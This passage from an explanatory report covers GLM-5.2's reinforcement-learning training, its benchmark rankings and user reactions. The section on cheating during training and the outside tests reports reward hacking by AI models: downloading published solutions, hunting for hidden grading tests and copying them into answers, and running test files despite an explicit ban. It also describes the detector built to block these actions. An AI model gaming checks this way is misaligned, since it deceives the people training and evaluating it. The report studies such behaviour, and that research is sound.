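Here *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later traces, and *γ* and *λ* set how quickly credit fades with distance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, *γ* was 1 and *λ* was 1 − 1/(1.5 × length). With run C's 50,000 tokens as the length, the factor for the first trace is about 0.67, so the −0.7 becomes −0.47. They describe this as an approximation, which they chose because an exact calculation would stop them from processing the traces in parallel.

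### How well the new method works

A critic makes groups unnecessary, so training can use each run as soon as it finishes. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this part of the method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and Z.ai also used it for GLM-5.2. The drawback is that the critic is a second large network and has to be accurate, because a bad prediction gives the main model a misleading signal. Hou and colleagues trained the critic on a large amount of data beforehand, updated it twice for every update of the main model and froze its attention layers, which had made its training unstable.

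The published tests used smaller models. On Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, Hou and colleagues raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. Li and colleagues tested the whole method, with compaction, on the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air:

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 59.8% | 21.3% |
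| Group-wise method with compaction | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| Full new method | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| Without equal weight for each token | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Without the correction for distance | 63.0% | 22.5% |

Almost all of the gain disappeared without token-level weighting, which suggests that the weighting problem in the example is serious in practice. Results were mixed when the model worked in a single window of 160,000 tokens without compaction. The new method scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 64.0% of ordinary reinforcement learning in a window of that size, but it did better on Terminal-Bench. Training with compaction therefore does not replace training on long contexts, and GLM-5.2's million-token window needs both.

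*Li²SAO* (2026) supports the choice of method for agents. It rebuilt the single-run method without the pretrained critic, which isn't public. The rebuilt version beat GRPO on agent tasks but lost to it on reasoning problems that need only one answer.

### slime and the merging of expert models

Z.ai runs its reinforcement learning on its slime framework. For GLM-5, it put the copies of the model that attempt tasks on different chips from the copy being trained. Those copies keep working while the training copy updates, and they regularly receive its new parameters. A central program divides the work among different kinds of task and can keep more than 1,000 attempts going at once. Z.ai discards an attempt if the version of the model that began it is too old.

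The two sides need exactly the same record of what happened in a run, so slime passes on the original token numbers, because converting text back into tokens can divide it differently. In sparse attention, some fast routines for picking the 2,048 most relevant tokens can give different selections for the same input, and with them GLM-5's performance collapsed after a few training steps. *GLM-5* reports that Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result and froze the indexers during reinforcement learning.

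Training a model for one skill can weaken another. GLM-5's last training stage repaired such losses with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. GLM-5's teachers were versions of itself from earlier stages. A token's score, called its advantage, is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely.

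For GLM-5.2, Z.ai says it used distillation to merge more than ten expert models into one in about two days. Distillation can be this quick because the student model gets feedback on each token, while a reinforcement learning run may take hours and end with a single pass or fail. The two days do not include the time Z.ai spent training the experts beforehand.

### Cheating during training

A pass-or-fail check rewards any answer that passes, even if the model didn't do the intended task. Exploiting this is called reward hacking, and Z.ai reported more potential cases with GLM-5.2 than with GLM-5.1. The technology site The Decoder called the disclosure "unusually candid". In programming tasks, the model downloaded published solutions from the internet or searched the file system for hidden grading material. Sometimes it used several commands to find the hidden tests and build their contents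 into its answer.

The increase could have occurred even if GLM-5.2 was no more inclined to cheat, because a more capable agent finds more shortcuts and a longer run gives it more chances to look for them. Whatever the cause, cheating would undermine the training, since each time a trick succeeds undetected, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

Z.ai added a two-stage detector. Simple rules first flag suspicious actions, and a language model then judges whether they are attempts to cheat. The rules take little enough compute to run on every command, but they can't easily distinguish a stolen solution from an ordinary download of a software library. A language model can use context to make that distinction, but running it on every command would take too much compute.

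When the detector confirms a case, it blocks the action and lets the run continue. The agent gains nothing from the shortcut but can still earn its reward by solving the task. Ending the run would discard the work already done, possibly hours of it, even when the alarm was false. It would also remove many of the hardest tasks from training if the model tries to cheat most often on those.

Blocking a cheating attempt removes its benefit but doesn't necessarily teach the model to stop trying, especially if the run later passes. The detector protects only training, so people who download the weights don't get it. Z.ai's finding covers suspicious actions during training and doesn't show how often the finished model cheats.

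### Outside tests of the finished model

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured that rate for one kind of cheating. For 89 command-line tasks, they placed the solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent could open, with a note explaining what the files were for. Software recorded any access, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Instruction to the agent | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
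|---|---|---|
| No warning | 44.9% | 34.5% |
| Avoid any unintended way to solve the task | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The first row is the weakest evidence of cheating, because nobody had told the agent to leave the folder alone. The second row is more worrying because GLM-5.2 opened the files in a quarter of the tasks despite a general warning. In one run with an explicit ban on reading the folder's contents, it ran the files instead, reasoning that this might be allowed.

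The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Each model had one run per task and instruction, so a gap of about ten percentage points could be chance. The two models also used different agent software. The ranking also depends on the kind of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's specification, GLM-5.2 cheated least of four models, though all four cheated in at least 78% of tasks. Roth and colleagues treat their own rates as lower bounds, because their software detects only the shortcuts they planted.

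*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) examined records of agents that had to improve another language model through further training. Each run scored 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of times the agent manipulated the evaluation. GLM-5.2 averaged 0.77, the lowest of six models, and GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 0.96. Most of GLM-5.2's violations involved writing training data from the test questions. It averaged 1.6 violations per run, but at most five of its 12 runs can have had any, because a single violation halves a run's score and the average was still 0.77. The sample is small, and the judge was GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor.

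Models other than GLM-5.2 also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all of them cheated.

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai tightened the automatic checks. According to the hosting company Baseten, each check had to accept a known correct solution and reject both an untouched task and an unfinished one before Z.ai used it in training. This blocks some shortcuts, but a copied correct solution would still pass. Pogorelec (2026) reported in October, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, that GLM-5.3 later cheated in tests by the security company Irregular.

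## The lead among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index

On 16 June, the day Z.ai released the weights, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models on its Intelligence Index. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave it 51 points, seven more than the next open-weight models and 11 more than GLM-5.1. The closed models' scores come from a second announcement that day, which introduced version 4.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

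| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (switched off at the time) | Closed | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 55 | $0.99 |
| **GLM-5.2** | **Open** | **51** | **$0.46** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 46 | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open | 44 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.05 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 43 | $0.31 |
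| GLM-5.1 | Open | 40 | $0.25 |

GLM-5.2 was five points behind the best available model and five ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranked it third among all available models. Fable 5's score of 60 includes some answers from Opus 4.8, which responded when Fable's safeguards blocked a request.

### How version 4.1 produces one number

The index is a weighted average of ten scores from nine tests. Artificial Analysis runs all nine itself, with the same prompts and settings for every model, so the index doesn't use developers' own figures. Z.ai reported 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, while Artificial Analysis measured 78. Outside groups wrote the questions or tasks for seven of the nine tests, and Artificial Analysis publishes how it runs and grades each one.

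Two tests of agents doing office work make up 34% of the index. In GDPval-AA v2, the agent produces finished files such as presentations and spreadsheets. In τ³-Bench Banking, from the company Sierra, the agent handles customer service for a bank and has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a simulated account. Coding makes up another 24%. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line jobs, and the model passes a job only if its work passes every check. In SciCode, the model writes programs that solve problems from scientific research.

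Science also makes up 24%. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,158 difficult academic questions, GPQA has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and CritPt has 70 unpublished problems in research-level physics. The remaining 18% covers general abilities. AA-LCR has 100 questions, each on a set of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and produces two scores, one for correct answers and one for avoiding hallucinations, which are wrong answers given when the model could have declined to answer.

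| Test | Weight | GLM-5.2 | Rise over GLM-5.1 | Index points | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 1524 (Elo) | – | 10.2 | about 2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 78% | 16 | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 14% | 27% | 15 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 40% | 12 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 25.1% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| SciCode | 8% | 50% | 7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
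| GPQA | 6% | 89% | 3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 71% | 9 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| CritPt | 6% | 21% | 16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 71.9% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The last two columns multiply each score and each rise by the test's weight. The announcement gives no GDPval-AA v2 rating for GLM-5.1, so the gain in that row is the 11-point total rise minus the gains in the other rows. The GDPval-AA score also has to be converted from Elo to a percentage. For AA-Briefcase, a test that joined the index later, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo score and divides by 2,000. The same formula converts GLM-5.2's GDPval-AA score of 1524 to 51.2%, or 10.2 index points. Adding the 40.8 points from the other rows gives a total of 51.0, so Artificial Analysis very probably used this formula for GDPval-AA in June.

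The 11-point improvement was mainly in agent work, which was Z.ai's stated aim. Terminal work and banking account for 4.7 points, the three science tests for 2.6, and GDPval-AA for most of the rest. Artificial Analysis nevertheless emphasised the gains in scientific reasoning. Factual knowledge barely changed. GLM-5.2 answered 25.1% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for GLM-5.1, and both attempted about 47%.

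GLM-5.2 solved 21% of CritPt's 70 problems, up from about 5%, which is equivalent to 11 more problems. The rise adds few points to the index, but it is hard to dismiss because the problems are unpublished and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

### What the composite hides

GLM-5.2's average of 51 combines very different results for different kinds of work. It passed 78% of the terminal tasks but only 27% of the banking ones. A company that wants an agent for customer accounts should look at the banking score, since a better score in physics won't help it.

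Artificial Analysis also chooses how much weight to give each kind of test. On version 4.0, which gave agents, coding, science and general abilities 25% each, Kimi K2.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 54 to 52 in April. Version 4.1 replaced some tests and gave agent work more weight, and DeepSeek moved ahead by 44 to 43. A lead of one or two points can easily depend on such choices. GLM-5.2's seven-point lead is less likely to depend on them, and its lead over GLM-5.1 is even less likely to, because its score rose on every component for which Artificial Analysis published a comparison.

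Artificial Analysis later corrected faults in some of the tests. In September it changed the answer keys for 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions. That test had a weight of 6%, so the wrong keys could have moved a model's total by up to one point. SciCode had failed some correct programs because they took longer than 60 seconds to run, and Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds. These faults affected all models, though not necessarily equally.

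GLM-5.2's inability to process images also had little effect on its score in the June index, since the index used only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The index barely measures performance in languages other than English. Raschka (2026) uses it as a broad check on new models but warns that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it. GLM-5.2's rank is therefore not evidence that IndexShare or any other single feature improved the model.

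### GDPval-AA and a ten-point gap

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight and produced the most quoted comparison from June, in which GLM-5.2 scored 1524 and GPT-5.5 scored 1514. It uses 220 tasks that OpenAI published in its GDPval dataset, covering 44 occupations. One task is to make a touring band's stage plan, a single page that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor and lists the inputs and outputs beside them. The model receives any reference files, can search the web and run commands, and has up to 250 turns to produce the file.

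A judge then compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which. The judge is itself a language model, drawn from a panel of three. Artificial Analysis fits Elo scores to all these verdicts, as chess federations do with the results of games, and sets the level of human experts at 1000. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a judge prefers model A to model B is:

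P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. The next table uses this formula to show how often judges should prefer GLM-5.2's work.

| Compared with | Elo score in June | GLM-5.2 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1514 | 51% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1418 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1328 | 76% |
| Human experts | 1000 | 95% |

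A ten-point Elo lead means that judges should prefer GLM-5.2 in 51.4% of comparisons. With one comparison on each of the 220 tasks, it would win about 113 and lose 107. It would take more than 4,000 direct comparisons to distinguish this advantage from chance. Ten Elo points correspond to a tenth of a point on the index.

The order of the two models isn't stable either. The announcement of version 4.1, published the same day, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1531, which would put it seven points ahead. A month later, after further comparisons, GLM-5.2 had 1514 and GPT-5.5 had 1494. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the page for a later version, gives margins of error of 18 to 27 points either way for the leading models. Artificial Analysis rightly called GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 "effectively level". GLM-5.2's leads over MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much larger than such margins.

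The bottom row of the table shows the limits of the method. Taken literally, the score means judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work to a human expert's 19 times out of 20, which seems implausible for a model that fails most of its banking tasks. The score measures which of two files a language model prefers, not whether a client could use either of them. The judges may also value presentation more than a client would.

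### Tokens and cost per task

GLM-5.2 reached its score partly by generating more text. It used an average of 43,000 output tokens per task, including 37,000 for reasoning before the answer. GLM-5.1 used 26,000 output tokens, MiniMax-M3 24,000, Kimi K2.6 35,000 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 37,000. DeepLearning.AI lists GLM-5.2's speed as 103 tokens per second, so 43,000 tokens would take about seven minutes. Opus 4.8 needed 6.4 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 needed 3.7.

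Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens, so the 43,000 output tokens per task cost about $0.19, including $0.16 for reasoning. That was 41% of the $0.46 total, and the remaining $0.27 paid for input. An agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step, and the host charges for it each time, though at a lower rate for text in its cache. At $1.40 per million new tokens and $0.26 per million cached ones, $0.27 pays for anything from about 190,000 tokens, if all were new, to just over a million, if all were cached.

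Artificial Analysis estimates the share of cached input from current measurements of the service, so the cost per task can change even if the model and its prices don't. In July it gave GLM-5.2's cost as $0.32 per task without explaining the change. A higher share of cached input is a plausible reason. At $0.32, output would account for about 60% of the cost.

DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.05 per task, about a ninth as much as GLM-5.2, but wrote only 14% fewer tokens, so the difference comes mostly from its lower price per token. Its output can't have cost more than about $1.35 per million tokens, even if its input had been free. GLM-5.2 cost 84% more per task than GLM-5.1, mainly because it used more tokens, since prices had hardly changed.

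Artificial Analysis also reported that GLM-5.2 was on the "Pareto frontier" of intelligence and cost, meaning that no other model scored at least as high for less money. Every model with a higher score cost at least twice as much. MiniMax-M3 was off the frontier because DeepSeek V4 Pro matched its score at less than a third of the cost.

A frontier can include both a very cheap, modest model and a very expensive, strong one, so GLM-5.2's place on it doesn't make it the best value. The choice depends on the work. Moving from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GLM-5.2 added seven index points and $0.41 per task, and moving from GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.5 added four more points and another $0.53. The extra $0.41 is wasted on a job DeepSeek can do reliably, but even the $0.94 difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is trivial if a failure takes an hour of an engineer's time.

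The cost per task of $0.46 is also an average over very different work, from single exam questions to jobs with hundreds of steps. A long programming session can cost many times more.

### From GLM-5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai had led the open-weight ranking before GLM-5.2. In February, its GLM-5 took first place with 50 points on version 4.0 of the index, the first open-weight model to reach 50 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis. By 20 April, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI led with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Ten days later it shared the lead with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put both six points behind GPT-5.5, then the strongest closed model.

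GLM-5.2's lead lasted 41 days. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57 the next day. Nobody could download the model yet, so GLM-5.2 kept the open-weight lead until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that date, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirms it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 remained easier to host. Kimi K3 also cost about three times as much per task in Artificial Analysis's July comparison.

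| Date in 2026 | Leading open-weight model | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | GLM-5 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 4.0 |
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 4.0 |
| 16 June, before GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 4.1 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 4.1 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 57 | 4.1 |
| 18 August | Kimi K3, level with GLM-5.3 (weights not yet public) | 60 | 4.1.1 |

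Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. The drop from 54 to 44 in June came from harder tests and new weightings, and the smaller update to version 4.1.1 also affects comparisons. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three tests and updated the banking test. It reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point. By mid-August, however, GLM-5.2 had risen two points to 53 and Kimi K3 three points to 60, although nobody had announced a change to either model.

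GLM-5.2 quickly lost ground to other open-weight models. On 17 August, Willison (2026) noted that an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched GLM-5.2's index score of 53. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind, with less than a twenty-fifth of GLM-5.2's parameters.

GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, entered the rankings a day later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 60, seven points above GLM-5.2, and tied with Kimi K3 at a lower cost per task ($0.68 against $0.84). Z.ai gained those seven points in two months without changing the base model. The best closed models at the time, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, scored 63 and 62. Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that GLM-5.3 would share the open-weight lead once Z.ai released its weights, which it had held back over cybersecurity risks. The weights have since become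 public.

Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index over the autumn. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 in September and version 5.0 in October replaced or revised all nine tests behind GLM-5.2's score of 51. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, which had counted for a fifth of the total in June. Its *GLM-5.3* now lists that model at 32 points at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 60 in August, and at a cost of $5.01 per task. The score fell because the new tests are harder and involve much longer jobs.

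The new index is also less favourable to text-only models. Its version of Humanity's Last Exam has 1,000 questions, of which 272 include an image. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. Since the exam counts for 10% of the index, about 2.7 points depend on questions whose images GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can't process.

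Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* now recommends the newer model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is third among all models on GDPval-AA v2.1, with 1856 Elo points, ten behind the leader and well within the margin of error. GDPval-AA v2.1 has a different reference point from the previous version, so this score can't be compared with GLM-5.2's 1524.

Artificial Analysis no longer publishes a ranking or current index score for GLM-5.2. It marks the model as "deprecated" and recommends GLM-5.3 instead. Missing scores are common, as only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 score in early November. Sixteen companies still offer GLM-5.2.

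## The view that open-weight agents are now good enough for daily work

Soon after the release, several well-known programmers and researchers said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model they could use as their main coding tool. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, had been using it "all day" and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver" (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*). He also found it "more to the point" than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

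David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, went further and put GLM-5.2 on a par with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI model GLM-5.2 poses challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The article only paraphrases him, and it also counts the Chinese models MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among "leading American systems", so his exact claim is uncertain.

Other users were most impressed by how long the model could keep working. Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions in his blog post *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. In one, the commentator Teortaxes wrote that GLM-5.2 "CAN work for hours" and that no Chinese agent had felt so solid before.

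These claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as the same. A programmer who checks every change can get a lot of use out of a model that fails one job in three, even if a better model exists. Someone who leaves an agent alone overnight needs it to finish correctly nearly every time. And a model can match its best rivals on hour-long jobs while none of them is reliable on longer ones.

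### Lambert's threshold

The researcher Nathan Lambert made the most careful argument that open-weight agents are good enough for daily work, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. He had expected the use of open models to grow rapidly once one of them matched Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Many developers had been paying for that combination since around the start of 2026, and an open-weight model that does the same work equally well should be useful to them too.

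Lambert judged that GLM-5.2 had reached this level 204 days after the release of Opus 4.5. Measured against that fixed threshold, the model was almost seven months behind the closed models. Mowshowitz reports that LiveBench, a general benchmark, ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which directly supports Lambert's claim.

Lambert's own trial was short. He used the model in Claude Code to prepare material for a course, and its abilities "immediately felt right". But he wrote that he was overdue to try recent rivals such as Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.1. His claim that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to feel right as a general agent therefore relied heavily on other people's experience.

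Mowshowitz accepts that open models will become good enough for more and more existing tasks, but points out that users also take on harder tasks and raise their standards. He saw only a narrow niche for GLM-5.2, because cheaper open models could handle easy work and people usually want the best model for hard work. He also thought its real ability was at most what its benchmark scores suggested. He suspected that Z.ai had trained it heavily on the output of Claude models, partly because it often identifies itself as Claude, and he expects models trained that way to do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence for such training is circumstantial, but the prediction can be checked in later tests.

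### The coding tests in June

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, reports results on many coding tests. The table lists six of these tests and the group that ran GLM-5.2 on each.

| Test | Who ran GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | The benchmark's makers | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
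| DeepSWE | Z.ai | 46.2 | 58 | 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Z.ai | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Z.ai | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 |

Z.ai's most impressive comparison came from FrontierSWE, a benchmark of open-ended technical projects that take hours to tens of hours. The 74.4 percent reported in The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* is a "dominance" score, which compares a model with the others on the leaderboard, not the share of projects GLM-5.2 completed.

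KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* makes it possible to work out what dominance means. In August, GLM-5.3 had an average rank of 4.50 and a dominance score of 78%, while Fable 5 had 2.88 and 88%. Both pairs fit a simple formula:

dominance = (number of systems − average rank) / (number of systems − 1)

Dominance is almost certainly the average share of rivals that a model outranks, because with 17 systems an average rank of 4.50 gives 12.5/16, or 78%, and 2.88 gives 88%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 ranked about equally well in June, but a model could score highly on this measure without finishing any project, as long as the others did worse.

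PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one NVIDIA H100 chip to improve a small language model through further training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that the official versions, which the small models' own developers had trained further, scored 51.1%. GLM-5.2 scored about two thirds of that. It is unclear whether it beat Opus 4.8, because Z.ai reports 37.2 for Opus, while *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports 34.1, which puts GLM-5.2 first.

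The gap is much wider on *SWE-Marathon*, a set of 20 large jobs such as building a C compiler in Rust or a working copy of the chat program Slack. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each job, while the agent gets two to ten. With their usual five attempts per job, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 13 of 100 runs and Opus 4.8 in 26. That difference is probably not chance, but GLM-5.2's lead of one run over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean anything. GLM-5.1 had succeeded only once.

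### DeepSWE and the cost of a solved task

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, is the best of these tests for comparing the models. Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, based on 91 open-source projects, and never published the solutions in those projects, according to Epoch AI, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Hand-written checks test how the finished program behaves, and each model attempts the full set four times.

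Datacurve also ran GLM-5.2 itself, with the same harness for every model. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. The results below are from Datacurve's leaderboard of 20 June, DeepSWE (2026). The last column is the average cost divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
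|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70% ± 4 | $21.63 | $30.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% ± 6 | $7.23 | $10.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% ± 2 | $13.22 | $22.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% ± 2 | $5.65 | $10.87 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44% ± 2 | $3.92 | $8.91 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 31% ± 1 | $2.82 | $9.10 |

These results support Lambert's view that open-weight agents have crossed the threshold of usefulness for daily work, but they count against parity with the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 solved far more tasks than Kimi K2.7-Code, and in Z.ai's own runs it scored more than twice GLM-5.1's 18%. But it scored 15 points below Opus 4.8 and 23 below GPT-5.5, and it also trailed the older GPT-5.4. It was 46% cheaper than GPT-5.5 per attempt but only 17% cheaper per solved task, not counting the time people spend on the failures.

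GLM-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on the older SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) draws its 1,865 problems from 41 software projects and is designed to resemble professional work. DeepSWE requires more independent work, with prompts about half as long and solutions that need 5.5 times as much code. GLM-5.2 may do relatively better when a prompt spells out the job than when the agent has to work out more of it alone. Z.ai also used a "tailored instruction prompt" on SWE-bench Pro, which could have helped its model.

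Whether GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depends on the harness. GLM-5.2 trails by four points in the harness used for the table above. It leads 82.7 to 78.9 when each model uses its best reported harness, although Z.ai removed the time limits for its own run. A gap of a few points on this test is therefore poor evidence that either model is better.

### Judging the finished work

GLM-5.2 did very well on arena leaderboards for web pages and visual design, where visitors compare two models' work side by side and vote for the one they prefer. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it came second to Fable 5 on Code Arena's web development board, with 1,593 Elo points against 1,654. Under the usual Elo formula, voters should prefer GLM-5.2's page to Fable 5's in about 41% of comparisons. On Design Arena, it led Fable 5 by roughly 10 points, according to Tom's Hardware,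 which is almost a tie.

These results are surprisingly good for a model that can't see the pages it builds. Willison had wrongly assumed that a great front-end model needed image input. But voters mainly see how a page looks and behaves in a short trial, and don't have to maintain the code or find out whether it fails in rare cases. Lambert also notes that Design Arena has a mixed reputation, especially among designers. On Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, GLM-5.2 at full reasoning effort roughly matched Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off.

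Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase comes closer to office work. Its tasks represent projects that take several weeks, and the agent has to find the relevant information among thousands of scattered pieces. GLM-5.2 came third with 1,266 Elo points, behind Fable 5 with 1,587 and Opus 4.8 with 1,356. Those scores imply that GLM-5.2's work would win 37% of comparisons with Opus 4.8's and 14% with Fable 5's.

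The cost difference was just as large. Fable 5 averaged $31 per task and GLM-5.2 $2.40, so twelve attempts by GLM-5.2 would cost $2.20 less than one by Fable 5. Repeated attempts help if a program can test the results automatically, as is often possible with code. With a business report, someone would have to read all twelve versions and recognise the best one.

### What users found

Individual trials can reveal problems that benchmarks miss. Willison tests new models by asking them to write the code for a drawing. GLM-5.2 produced a very good animated pelican on a bicycle, though its feet didn't stay on the pedals. Its opossum on an electric scooter was hardly recognisable and didn't move, whereas GLM-5.1 had drawn Willison's favourite opossum of all. This suggests that an update can make a model worse at some things, although a single drawing is hard to generalise from.

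The reports Mowshowitz collected differ widely. The researcher Jeremy Howard found GLM-5.2 "at least" as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and praised its handling of long contexts. Another user, typebulb, informally tested it side by side with Opus 4.8 and found that it was excellent at puzzle-like programming problems but struggled with real ones and ignored basic instructions. Typebulb also found it more expensive than Opus after counting the extra time it took.

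A third user, Michał Wadas, asked GLM-5.2 to add custom error pages to a server cluster, a job that Opus 4.8 had failed the day before. GLM-5.2 did it in two hours for $7.32. It had planned to take the same approach as Opus, but ruled it out after finding Opus's abandoned attempt in the project's history. The comparison was therefore not a fair one, because the two models had different starting points.

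Several complaints concern the tools around the model, such as Claude Code, which in Lambert's trial sometimes tried to send GLM-5.2 an image. This broke the session and forced him to clear the context by hand. Theo, another developer in Mowshowitz's collection, said that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort were both cheaper and more capable than GLM-5.2. Users can narrow the cost gap by lowering GLM-5.2's effort too. According to The Decoder, Z.ai's own chart shows that the "High" setting is almost as good at coding as "Max" and uses far fewer tokens.

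All these people chose to post about the model, and few of them tested it blind. Their reports are good evidence that some experienced programmers found GLM-5.2 useful for real work, but we can't tell from them how often it would satisfy an average programmer or whether the enthusiasm lasted.

Some institutions made GLM-5.2 part of their routine service. SCRP (2026), a computing service for economists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was using the model for its assistant within days of the release. A bug in the software that ran the model limited the context to 300,000 tokens, less than a third of the advertised window.

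### Z.ai's August figures

In August, Z.ai published new results for GLM-5.2 alongside its results for GLM-5.3. The weights of GLM-5.2 had not changed, so any difference from the June results must come from the tests, the settings, the competing models or chance.

| Test | GLM-5.2 in June | GLM-5.2 in August | GLM-5.3 in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 67.5 | 78.1 |
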